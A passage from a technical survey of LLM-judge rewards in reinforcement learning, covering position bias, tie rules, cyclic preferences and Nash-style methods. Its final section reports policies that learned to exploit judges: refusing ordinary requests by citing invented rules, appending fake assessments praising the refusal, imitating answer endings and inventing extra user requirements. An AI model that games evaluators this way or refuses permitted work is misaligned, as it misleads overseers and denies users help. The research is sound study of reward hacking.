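In the useful groups, better answers still tend to get higher rewards. When exactly one of the three answers loses, it is the worst 51% of the time and the best 19% of the time. These percentages don't depend on b, because an answer's odds of losing are e^(−d−b), so the bias multiplies all three odds by the same factor. A strong constant bias therefore wastes computation but doesn't train the policy to write worse answers.

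The reward signal also depends on whether the judge returns a winner or probabilities. When b = 3, a judge that always names the more probable winner would pass all three answers every time, which leaves no signal. If the judge returns probabilities, GRPO can recover most of the signal by dividing by the rewards' small standard deviation. The advantages are then −1.30, 0.18 and 1.13, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for a fair judge. But this division also magnifies errors, so a mistake of 2 percentage points in one probability can shift an advantage by roughly as much as a real difference in quality.

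Judging each pair in both orders centres the win rates on 50%, but it doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. With b = 3, the best and worst answers are still only 5 percentage points apart, because most answers win in one order and lose in the other.

A bias of 1 is realistic. Xu and colleagues found that RRM-7B, the judge that scored close to 50% on PPE-IFEval, was right on 75.8% of pairs in one order and 29.6% in the other. If all the pairs had the same quality gap, those figures would correspond to a bias of about 1 in one direction or the other. So order influenced the judge's verdicts far more than quality did, but the judge was not simply guessing.

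For b to cancel, it must also be the same for every answer in the group. If the policy's answer always comes first, any wording that strengthens the judge's preference for the first slot raises the reward. Judging both orders removes that direct gain, because the same wording lowers the answer's score when it comes second.

### When slot bias adds noise

Randomising the slots is good practice when collecting labels for a reward model, but it can backfire inside a GRPO group. Suppose a separate coin toss places each of the three answers before or after the reference. With b = 3, the slot almost entirely determines which answers win. If exactly one answer loses, it is now the worst of the three 36% of the time and the best 30% of the time, which is close to random.

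A pipeline that judges each answer once should therefore put every answer in a group in the same slot. It can choose that slot at random for each group. The average reward will then vary between groups, but subtracting the group mean removes that variation.

The all-pairs design has a similar problem if a script always puts the answer that comes earlier in the list first. With 16 equally good answers and b = 1, the first answer in the list should win 73% of its comparisons and the last only 27%. This doubles the variance of the rewards compared with choosing each pair's order by coin toss. As long as list order is unrelated to the text, these reward differences average out over many groups, but they obscure small differences in quality.

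The circular design avoids this if the prompt keeps the list order. Each answer then appears once in the first slot and once in the second, so equally good answers all have an expected win rate of 50%. The disadvantage is that each reward depends on only two comparisons.

### When the policy controls the slot

A policy can exploit slot bias if it can influence where its answers appear or how strongly order affects the verdict. The next two cases are calculated from the simple model, not observed in training runs.

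Suppose a server generates several answers at once and adds each to a list when it finishes. A script then compares all pairs, always putting the earlier answer first. Shorter answers usually finish sooner, so they appear in the first slot more often. With four equally good answers and b = 1, the expected results are:

| Order of completion | Comparisons in the first slot | Expected win rate | Advantage at these win rates |
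|---|---|---|---|
| First (shortest) | 3 of 3 | 73% | 1.34 |
| Second | 2 of 3 | 58% | 0.45 |
| Third | 1 of 3 | 42% | −0.45 |
| Fourth (longest) | 0 of 3 | 27% | −1.34 |

GRPO would make short answers more likely, even though length does not affect quality in this example and the judge has no length bias. If the judge favoured the second slot, the same script would reward long answers.

The policy would also sacrifice quality for speed. Moving an answer from last place to first changes its slot bonus from −b to +b, so the answer can lose up to 2b in quality before its win rate falls. With b = 1, a fair judge would prefer the original answer 88% of the time after the full 2-point loss.

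Sorting answers by length to make processing more efficient would create the same incentive as assigning slots by completion order, and sorting them alphabetically would reward certain opening words. Shuffling the answers before assigning slots, or judging every pair in both orders, solves the problem. An auditor can detect it by checking whether the slot correlates with length or any other feature of the text.

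### When a flip counts as half a win

Judging each pair in both orders prevents the policy from gaining through the position of its answer, but the reward rule must still assign a value when the verdict changes with the order. Rubric-ARM gives an answer 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one and 0 if it loses in both. The policy can therefore raise a losing answer's reward from 0 to 0.5 by making the judge's verdict depend on order.

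The expected reward is the average of logistic(d + b) and logistic(d − b). The table shows what happens if an answer's wording could change b:

| Slot bias b | Answer worse by 2 | Equal answer | Answer better by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

When a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, weak answers earn more reward than they otherwise would and strong answers earn less. If the bias is large enough, both earn about 0.5.

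GRPO can make half a win as valuable as a full one. If three of four answers score 0, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 whether it scores 0.5 or 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The incentive to earn half wins is strongest when the policy usually loses, as it might early in training against a strong reference such as the best of 30 samples. It is weaker against the policy's own greedy answer, which is likely to be of similar quality, and it reverses once the policy wins more often than it loses.

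To exploit the half-win rule, the policy would need to write in a way that makes order matter more. Judges are more sensitive to order when a comparison is difficult, so a vague answer might have this effect. The policy could also write that the first response is better, which would help in one order and hurt in the other. But a sentence that persuaded the judge to prefer the policy's own answer would win in both orders and receive twice the reward. A policy able to manipulate the judge through its text would probably learn to do that instead, so the half-win rule is unlikely to be the main weakness of such a pipeline.

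*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* leaves tied answers out of the update, which weakens the incentive to produce ties. A tied answer isn't penalized as a loss would be, but training doesn't make it more likely.

### BRPO's stricter rule

BRPO gives an answer +1 if the judge scores it above the reference in every vote, and −1 otherwise. If the votes cover both orders, an answer whose verdict flips with the order gets −1, the same as one that loses in both, so the policy earns +1 only for answers that win in both orders.

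Jia and colleagues use these rewards directly as advantages, without subtracting the group mean. They argue that the advantages already have an expected value of zero because the reference comes from the same group as the answers. They give no proof, and the claim holds only under certain conditions.

A random draw is equally likely to make either of two answers, A and B, the reference. If the judge prefers A with probability p in a single vote, A's expected reward against B is 2p − 1 and B's expected reward against A is 1 − 2p, so the two average to zero. This requires a judge that never gives equal scores and whose verdict doesn't depend on which answer is the reference. A tie earns −1 whichever answer is the reference, so ties pull the average below zero. BRPO also compares the reference with itself. If that always produces a tie, the average reward in a group of 16 is −1/16, or about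 −0.06, even when the rewards from the other comparisons average to zero.

Multiple votes cause a larger shift. If two answers are equally good and the judge decides at random, the candidate wins both of two independent votes only a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.5. Slot bias can move this average in either direction. Jia and colleagues do not say which slot the candidate takes, so the next table covers several possibilities. It assumes 16 equally good answers and treats all 16 comparisons alike.

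| Votes | Slot bias b | Chance of earning +1 | Average reward | Groups discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 50% | 0 | 2% |
| One, candidate always first | 1 | 73% | +0.46 | 34% |
| One, candidate always first | 3 | 95% | +0.91 | 99% |
| Two | 0 | 25% | −0.50 | 40% |
| Two, one in each order | 1 | 20% | −0.61 | 61% |
| Two, one in each order | 3 | 5% | −0.91 | over 99% |

The last column reflects a filter that Jia and colleagues added to deal with unusually strong or weak references. It discards a group if the average reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6, which with 16 answers means at least 13 wins or at most 3. The filter prevents a strong slot bias from dominating the updates, but only by discarding nearly all the data.

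The filter also discards more groups from a decisive judge than from a random one. If a judge ranks 16 answers perfectly, the number of wins depends only on the reference's rank and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15. Seven of those 16 outcomes trigger the filter, so it discards 44% of groups. If the judge picks each winner at random, the filter discards only 2%. A low discard rate is therefore not evidence of a good judge.

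In the basic policy-gradient method, shifting the average reward away from zero by adding the same constant to every reward makes the update noisier but doesn't change its expected value. This no longer holds if the algorithm divides each answer's contribution by its length, as standard GRPO does. If BRPO keeps that division, a constant c adds c times the average of 1/length to the policy's objective, so a negative c would favour longer answers and a positive c shorter ones.

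Writing-Zero's results show no sign of a large effect. Its answers averaged 1,292 in length, compared with 1,251 for a model that Jia and colleagues trained on example answers and 1,872 for a policy trained with a pointwise reward model. Requiring two votes instead of one raised Writing-Zero's score from 8.29 to 8.35 on WritingBench and from 3.84 to 3.86 on the team's own test, so the stricter rule made little difference to quality either.

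Jia and colleagues leave open whether an answer with conflicting votes should earn 0 or −1. If the votes cover both orders, a reward of 0 keeps the average at zero, because whatever one answer gains in a comparison, the other loses. But 0 is halfway between −1 and +1, so this is the half-win rule on a different scale and creates the same incentive. A reward of −1 removes the incentive but lowers the average, which subtracting the group mean brings back to zero.

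## Cyclic verdicts during reinforcement learning

A pairwise judge that sees every pair in both orders can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When its verdicts supply the reward, such a cycle can reduce the differences between rewards within one group of answers. Over many rounds, it can also let a policy keep beating its previous version without getting any better.

### Filtering cycles within a group

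Liu and colleagues, who measured the cycle rates of current judges, also designed a reward that removes cycles before GRPO uses the verdicts. They call it Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR). Suppose a judge compares four answers and prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D, C to D, and D to A. TCR then works as follows:

1. Build the preference graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair and no arrow for a tie.
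2. Order the answers. Any answer without losses goes to the front and any answer without wins goes to the back. If there are none, the answer with the most wins minus losses comes next. The rule then repeats on the remaining answers. Here A and B both have two wins and one loss, and taking A first gives the order A, B, C, D.
3. Drop every arrow that contradicts the order, which here is only D's win over A.
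4. Score each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

| Answer | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | GRPO advantage | Wins minus losses, after step 3 | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1.00 | +2 | 1.26 |
| B | +1 | 1.00 | +1 | 0.63 |
| C | −1 | −1.00 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | −1 | −1.00 | −2 | −1.26 |

TCR can separate A from B and C from D, which the unfiltered verdicts can't do. It is designed to keep the largest set of verdicts that fits a single ranking. An exact search is too slow for large groups of answers, so step 2 uses a shortcut that takes less than a millisecond for up to eight.

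The result depends on how the shortcut breaks ties. If it takes B first instead of A, it drops A's win over B, and B gets the highest score although the judge preferred A. Such ties are common, because a single wrong verdict that creates a cycle among otherwise consistent ones always leaves at least two answers tied when the rule has to choose. If a script lists answers as they finish, breaking ties by list order would bring back the incentive for short answers, so a random choice is safer.

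When the verdicts on three answers form a cycle, they contain no evidence about which verdict is wrong. Plain win rates give all three answers the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. TCR drops one verdict anyway and produces advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as for a clear ranking.

### How much the filter helps

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. They ran each method five times and tested the policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the scorer. The table gives means and standard deviations.

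| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Pointwise scores | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
| Plain win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Drop a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR beats the plain win rate by 1.3 points. If the two methods were equally good, five runs of each would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

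The HodgeRank result is a useful check on that figure. HodgeRank, a ranking method from 2011, chooses scores whose differences match the verdicts as closely as possible, counting a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. When the judge compares every pair, each answer's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers. GRPO's normalisation cancels that division, so HodgeRank and the plain win rate should give the policy the same training signal, except perhaps for ties. The 0.9-point gap between them is therefore probably mostly noise, and TCR leads HodgeRank by only 0.4 points.

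A second experiment makes a small gain more plausible. With each of four judge prompts, TCR beat the plain win rate, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The average lead was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.3 if the runs were independent. With a smaller policy, Qwen3-8B, and a different training algorithm, the lead was 0.6 points.

The gain should be small, because TCR changes the reward only in groups that contain a cycle. In other groups it drops nothing, and its scores match the win rates after normalisation if ties count as half a win. This judge and prompt produced cycles in 6.7% of four-answer groups on RewardBench 2. The rate in training may be higher, since answers from a single policy are closer in quality.

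Language models scored all the benchmarks, so the gains may not reflect what people prefer. GPT-4.1 comes from a different developer than the training judge, which makes it less likely that the policy gained only by learning Qwen's quirks. But if both judges favour long or confident answers, the benchmark will count those traits as improvements. On WritingBench, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored, TCR raised the larger policy's score from 8.44 to 8.56 but left the smaller one's almost unchanged, at 8.37 compared with 8.39.

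Liu and colleagues also read the poor result from reversing verdicts as evidence that cycles come from uncertainty rather than firmly wrong preferences. But the difference from the plain win rate is 0.6 points, which is too small to support that conclusion.

### Systematic errors pass through the filter

TCR targets random errors by design. Like the ELSPR filter for a judge's training data, it leaves a consistent preference for longer answers untouched.

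It can even reinforce such a bias. In the four-answer example, suppose A is the longest answer and D the shortest. The judge picks the longer answer in every pair except A and D, where it correctly chooses D because A contains a serious mistake. TCR then drops D's win, the only verdict based on content.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 85% of the verdicts that the filter removed were errors, although errors made up only about 20% of all verdicts. The simulations assumed that a true ranking exists and that errors are independent, and they used groups of 8 to 12 answers with error rates of 10% to 30%. Current judges probably make random errors on only 2% to 3% of verdicts, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of how often the filter is right in practice.

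### How a policy can keep winning without improving

Many pipelines use self-play, which compares a policy's answers with other answers from the same policy or an earlier version of it. Self-play can go wrong if the judge's preferences form a cycle among styles that the policy can adopt on many prompts.

Suppose a judge prefers detailed answers to short ones, friendly answers to detailed ones, and short answers to friendly ones, each 70% of the time. The policy starts with short answers, and in each round it switches to the style that beats its previous version.

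| Round | Style | Win rate against previous version | Win rate against original version | Win rate against an even mix of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Detailed | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | Friendly | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | Short | 70% | 50% | 50% |

In each round, the policy wins 70% of comparisons with its previous version, yet after three rounds it is back where it began. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three such gains in a row would give it a 93% win rate over the original. This counts as exploitation because the policy has earned reward from a defect in the judge without writing better answers. However, the gain disappears when the policy is compared with any fixed mix of opponents.

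The policy doesn't need to switch styles completely. If half of its answers are short, a quarter detailed and a quarter friendly, detailed answers win 55% of comparisons against that mix, short ones 50% and friendly ones 45%. GRPO makes detailed answers more common, and friendly ones then win more often.

TCR doesn't stop this. Suppose a group has two short answers, a detailed answer and a friendly answer, and the judge ties the two short ones and follows the cycle on every other pair. The detailed answer has one more win than it has losses, so TCR ranks it first and drops the friendly answer's win over it. The detailed answer's score rises from +1 to +2, the friendly answer's falls from −1 to −2, and the short answers stay at 0. GRPO converts both sets of scores into the same advantages.

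Random errors alone can't make a policy go in circles, because they weaken the judge's average preferences without reversing them. The policy can circle only if those average preferences form a cycle.

A fixed reward model also prevents circling, since it ranks all answers on one scale. Comparing every answer with a stored reference answer does too, because the reference never changes. However, the policy then learns only to beat that reference. In this example, if the reference is a short answer, the best reply is always a detailed one, even though a friendly answer would beat the detailed one.

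### When the circling dies out

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when repeated training settles down and when it oscillates. They studied Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which maximises the policy's win rate minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. Their model of repeated training has these settings:

- 1/β is the weight of the drift penalty.
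- λ is the share of opponents that come from the current policy instead of a fixed source.
- α measures how far the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (it never changes) to 1 (it is always the latest version).

For three answers in a cycle, each beating the next with probability 0.5 + a, a policy that starts close to the even mix, but not exactly at it, keeps oscillating if

α² + a²β²λ² / 3 > 1.

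A separate theorem gives a condition under which training always settles. The next table applies both results to the 70% cycle (a = 0.2), with all opponents drawn from the current policy (λ = 1).

| Reference policy | Oscillates if the penalty weight is below | Certain to settle if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (α = 0) | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Mostly follows the policy (α = 0.9) | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| Always the latest version (α = 1) | any weight | no weight |

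A fixed reference therefore allows much more aggressive training before circling begins. Mixing in answers from an older policy also helps, because it lowers λ. Chen and colleagues found that the settings that promote circling are also harmful when preferences are consistent, because they push the policy towards giving one answer almost every time.

With α = 1 and a penalty weight of 1, a policy near the even mix takes about 55 rounds to complete one circle, so a run of only a few rounds would look like steady movement in one direction.

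The paper's experiments simulated policies choosing among four answers and did not train language models. The preferences came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers on several qualities. For each pair of answers, the researchers picked one quality at random and let its ratings decide the preference. This produced 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly consistent ones. Oscillation was common among the cyclic sets. However, choosing the quality separately for each pair helped create those cycles, so they are weak evidence of how often real preferences are cyclic.

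### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

If one answer beats all the others, the best policy is to give that answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a cycle can leave "best" undefined, and proposes replacing the usual objective with a sequential game.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is named after the Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding.

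The better-known alternative is *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Munos, Valko and colleagues train a preference model that reads two answers together, so it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, and its worst win rate is always 50%. In the three-style example, the equilibrium is the even mix, whereas any single style would lose to another 70% of the time.

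The equilibrium can differ sharply from the policy that maximizes a single score. Suppose detailed answers beat short ones 90% of the time, short answers beat friendly ones 60% of the time, and friendly answers beat detailed ones 60% of the time. Detailed answers have the highest average win rate, 65%, so a reward model fitted to all three pairs would rank them first. The Nash policy instead gives friendly answers two-thirds of the time and each of the other styles one-sixth, because detailed answers lose to friendly ones.

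The guarantee covers only the judge's preferences. If a judge consistently prefers longer answers, the Nash policy writes the longest answers it can, just as a policy trained on a reward model would.

### What the training methods guarantee

In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) and related methods, the policy plays against its own latest version, and training favours answers that win more than half the time. As Munos and colleagues explain, self-play is usually guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium only for the average of all the versions, while the latest version may keep oscillating. In the three-style example, the average is the even mix, but using it would mean storing every version and picking one at random for each answer.

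"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proposes Nash-MD, an algorithm that trains the policy against a blend of its current and starting versions. The paper proves that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of a game that includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. After T rounds, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, bringing this bound down to 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds. The proof assumes exact preferences and a separately adjustable probability for every possible answer, which no language model has.

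In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) prove faster convergence for the latest version of the policy. With a drift penalty, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor each round. An extragradient method takes a trial step, checks the preferences there, and then takes the real step from the original position. In the three-style example with α = 1 and a penalty weight of 1, ordinary updates move the policy about 0.7% further from the even mix each round, whereas a textbook extragradient step moves it about 0.7% closer.

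*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses self-play with a more realistic kind of policy. It proves that the latest version of the policy converges, but also identifies a possible stability problem and adds a step to address it.

Evidence from trained language models is more limited. Munos and colleagues trained policies to summarise text and had PaLM 2 Large compare 14 of them. The best version of Nash-MD, which trained against a mixture with only one-eighth weight on the starting policy, beat ordinary RLHF 60% of the time and self-play 59% of the time. Self-play and RLHF were about even. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but lost to the self-play policy 79% of the time, which illustrates the weakness of training against a fixed opponent. The researchers did not tune the methods carefully and warn against treating the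 results as proof that one is better.

### Preference models with room for cycles

A preference model that reads two answers together needs a separate call for every pair. General preference models avoid this cost by giving each answer a vector, which they compute once. The log-odds that answer i beats answer j are then

s(i, j) = v_iᵀ W v_j,

where W is a matrix that makes s(j, i) equal to −s(i, j).

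If the vectors are two-dimensional and of equal length, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that answer i beats answer j are c × sin(angle of i − angle of j) for some constant c. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart form a perfect cycle, and with c = 0.98, each beats the next 70% of the time.

But no fourth point on that circle can beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) that adding dimensions helps but doesn't remove the problem. For any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle for which no answer can beat every member. This is a serious limitation for a reward, since a correct answer should be able to beat three flawed ones even if the judge can't rank the flawed ones.

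Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score to the formula:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + v_iᵀ W v_j.

The scores r represent the consistent ranking and the vectors represent the cycles, so a clearly better answer needs only a high r. Under mild assumptions, any set of preferences splits into these two kinds of component in exactly one way. HodgeRank makes a similar split but discards the cyclic part. Huang and colleagues also propose a self-play method that starts with the ranking and introduces the cycles later, so the policy learns general quality first.

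HRC improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 over both Bradley–Terry and general preference models, for example by 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Policies trained with HRC also did better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard than SPPO policies trained with the older preference models. These results don't show that the cycles were real. The labels in RewardBench 2 can't form a cycle, so the accuracy gain must come from something else, such as a more flexible model.

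### Whether real policies go in circles

None of these studies reports a language model cycling while training on an AI judge. The evidence for cycling comes from proofs and simulations. However, the training experiments mostly compared finished policies, and comparing successive versions of one policy would be more likely to reveal cycling.

The available comparisons suggest that strong cycles between whole policies are uncommon. Among the 14 policies that Munos and colleagues compared, the only cycles involved four policies whose win rates against each other were between 49% and 51%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycle in the average win rates of 20 models when they used both orders and repeated calls.

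This is plausibly because a cycle on one prompt may involve particular facts or phrases that don't appear on the next prompt, and cycles that point in different directions cancel in the average. A policy would go in circles across a whole dataset only if the same cycle between styles recurred on many prompts. It could still circle on particular kinds of prompt, which an average win rate would hide.

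### Are cycles errors or real preferences?

Liu and colleagues treat cycles mainly as random errors to remove, though they acknowledge that TCR may discard valid preferences when answers have different strengths. Munos and colleagues treat cycles as preferences a policy should respect. They describe a population with three types of people, where each type cares about only one of the three possible comparisons between three answers. Their pooled preferences form a cycle in which each answer beats the next in two-thirds of comparisons. A small change in the groups' sizes makes a reward model switch from one answer to another, whereas the Nash policy gives all three answers and changes their shares only slightly.

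That argument is weaker for a single AI judge, which doesn't represent different groups of people. Its cycles can still have a systematic cause if it combines several criteria. Suppose it ranks three answers as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but if the judge chooses whichever answer wins on more criteria, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

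*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the inconsistency comes from merging criteria. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B a checklist for each of 100 prompts and had it compare answers either on the whole checklist at once or on one item at a time. They averaged the verdicts over both answer orders and five calls, which reduces position bias and random error. Judging items separately produced fewer cycles but did not eliminate them.

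Merging criteria therefore seems to be part of the cause, but the test doesn't show how large a part. Two answers often satisfy a single item equally well, and the resulting ties would lower the cycle rate by themselves. Five calls may also leave enough random error to create cycles among answers of similar quality.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a policy with PROSPER, a method that trains on the checklist item where the policy does worst for each prompt. PROSPER raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's Arena-Hard score from 42.4 to 49.2, with GPT-5 mini as the scorer. When the benchmark controlled for style, the gain shrank from 6.8 points to 1.9. Much of the improvement therefore came from features such as length and formatting, which a method for handling cycles doesn't correct.

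Both sides of the dispute can be right about different cycles. Random errors average out over enough calls, so filtering them can make the reward less noisy but isn't needed to prevent circling. A cycle that remains after averaging over calls and orders comes from the judge's criteria, and dropping one of its verdicts in each group only hides the conflict. A pipeline can instead score each criterion separately and add the scores with fixed weights. Each answer then has a single total, so no cycle is possible, but someone has to decide how much accuracy, clarity and tone should count.

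## What policies have learned to exploit

None of the training runs described so far showed a policy benefiting from slot bias or preference cycles. But policies have repeatedly learned to exploit judges through the text of their answers, sometimes so well that a second, stronger judge approved too.

### A controlled test with a reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, ran the most complete experiment of this kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the reference judge and treated its scores as correct. It rated answers from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) during up to 1,200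 steps of GRPO, while the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The reference judge never rewarded a policy directly, but it wasn't fully independent of the training, because the small judges had learned from its labels.

There were two types of small judges. Non-reasoning judges output a score immediately and had learned only from the reference judge's scores. Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking before scoring. They had learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (error)² / 81, where the error is the distance from the reference score, so an error of 3 points gave a reward of 0.89.

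With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually reached the maximum training score of 9. Their reference scores peaked and then fell, and by the end of training every policy was exploiting its judge severely. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent exploitation either. Liu and colleagues tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the largest non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy, and saw similar exploitation every time. A rough calculation suggests why. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β = 0.1, a bonus of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling. If all other answers earn equal rewards, a kind of answer that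 the policy first wrote once in 10,000 attempts would then make up 69% of its output. A weight of 0.5 would keep that share below 0.1%, but would hold back real improvements just as strongly.

### When the reference judge approves of bad answers

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained with them earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge. Their reference scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

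Liu and colleagues read the answers behind these scores. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing an invented rule, then add text that looked like an outside assessment praising the refusal. It did this consistently across the more than 100 answers they inspected. When a user asked for an essay, the policy refused to write it, and the reference judge gave the answer a high score.

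The judge's prompt already marked where the answer began and ended, and it instructed the judge to treat any content crafted to earn a high score as a sign of very poor quality. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the reference judge still missed it.

The paper describes reasoning judges as more effective because the resulting policies score well with the reference judge. For the Llama policy, that score clearly didn't measure usefulness. The two Qwen policies did less well on an outside benchmark, and some of their improvement may have been real.

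The strategy may have worked on both judges because the small training judge, in learning to imitate the large reference judge's reasoning, also copied its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without this imitation, the policies fooled only the judge that rewarded them. If this explanation is right, a reference judge gives the least protection when the training judge has learned from it.

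### Arena-Hard and the pairwise runs

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, and Liu and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. The scores below are win rates in per cent, adjusted for length and formatting. The baseline, which scores 50 by definition, was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts.

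| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

By these figures, a small policy matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and far outscored a nearly nine times larger model from its own family. Correcting for length and formatting didn't expose the problem, because the policy exploited a different weakness.

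The pairwise policy came from a smaller experiment, in which Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3-8B judges to choose between two answers. The non-reasoning judge matched the reference judge's choice on 90.0% of test pairs, and the reasoning judge did so on 94.8%. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the other answers in its group. Much as in the pointwise runs, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge declined in the reference judge's evaluation, while the one trained with the reasoning judge improved.

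This second policy had learned a strategy suited to comparisons. It added text that imitated the end of the answer, praised itself repeatedly, and restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to accept the extra requirements as the user's own and marked the other answer down for missing them.

Liu and colleagues do not report which answer came first in the pairwise training comparisons, or whether they ran each comparison in both orders. Their reward formula has one verdict per opponent, so they probably didn't average over both orders. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to ignore order. Slot bias may therefore have made the reward noisier, but it can't explain the policy's rank on Arena-Hard, where a preference for one slot would help every model in the same way.

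Without the adjustment for length and formatting, the pairwise policy had win rates of 97.2% on hard prompts and 99.2% on creative writing. These correspond to leads of about 3.5 and 4.8 on the Bradley–Terry scale, larger than most of the slot biases estimated earlier. If the policy's answers were worse than the baseline's, deceiving the judge raised its Bradley–Terry score by more than these leads.

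Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses. Arena-Hard can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more stable. So their results don't show how well the strategy would work on a benchmark judge from another developer.

### Why agreement scores didn't predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The table compares those figures with what happened to the policies.

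| Pointwise judge | Agreement | Reference score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B non-reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
| 14B non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 4B reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |

The reference score fell when a policy was trained against the judge with the highest agreement, and rose with the judge that had the second-lowest agreement. The 4B reasoning judge and the 8B judge trained without imitation had nearly the same agreement but led to opposite outcomes. Agreement also didn't identify a judge that was safe to train against, because some of the answers behind the rising scores were deceptive.

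The length of a judge's reasoning was a better predictor, but only of the reference score. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8B judge that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. The 43-token version led to the most severe exploitation, the 200-token version to stronger policies, and the 982-token version to the highest reference scores.

A static test can miss a judge's weakness because it measures the average error on existing answers, which here came from a pool of other models. Training instead searches for the answers the judge overrates most. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the judge. A test of 738 answers has only a 7% chance of including one, and a single bad score would barely change the measured agreement. A training run with 1,024 answers per step produces more than 1.2 million answers in 1,200 steps, so the trick would appear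 about 120 times even if the policy never learned to use it more often.

When a single answer beats the rest of its group, GRPO gives it a large advantage, however small its lead, so even these rare successes push the policy strongly towards the trick. This could explain the long slow phase before the reference scores rose sharply, although the experiment did not track how often the trick appeared.

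### When accuracy does help to predict exploitation

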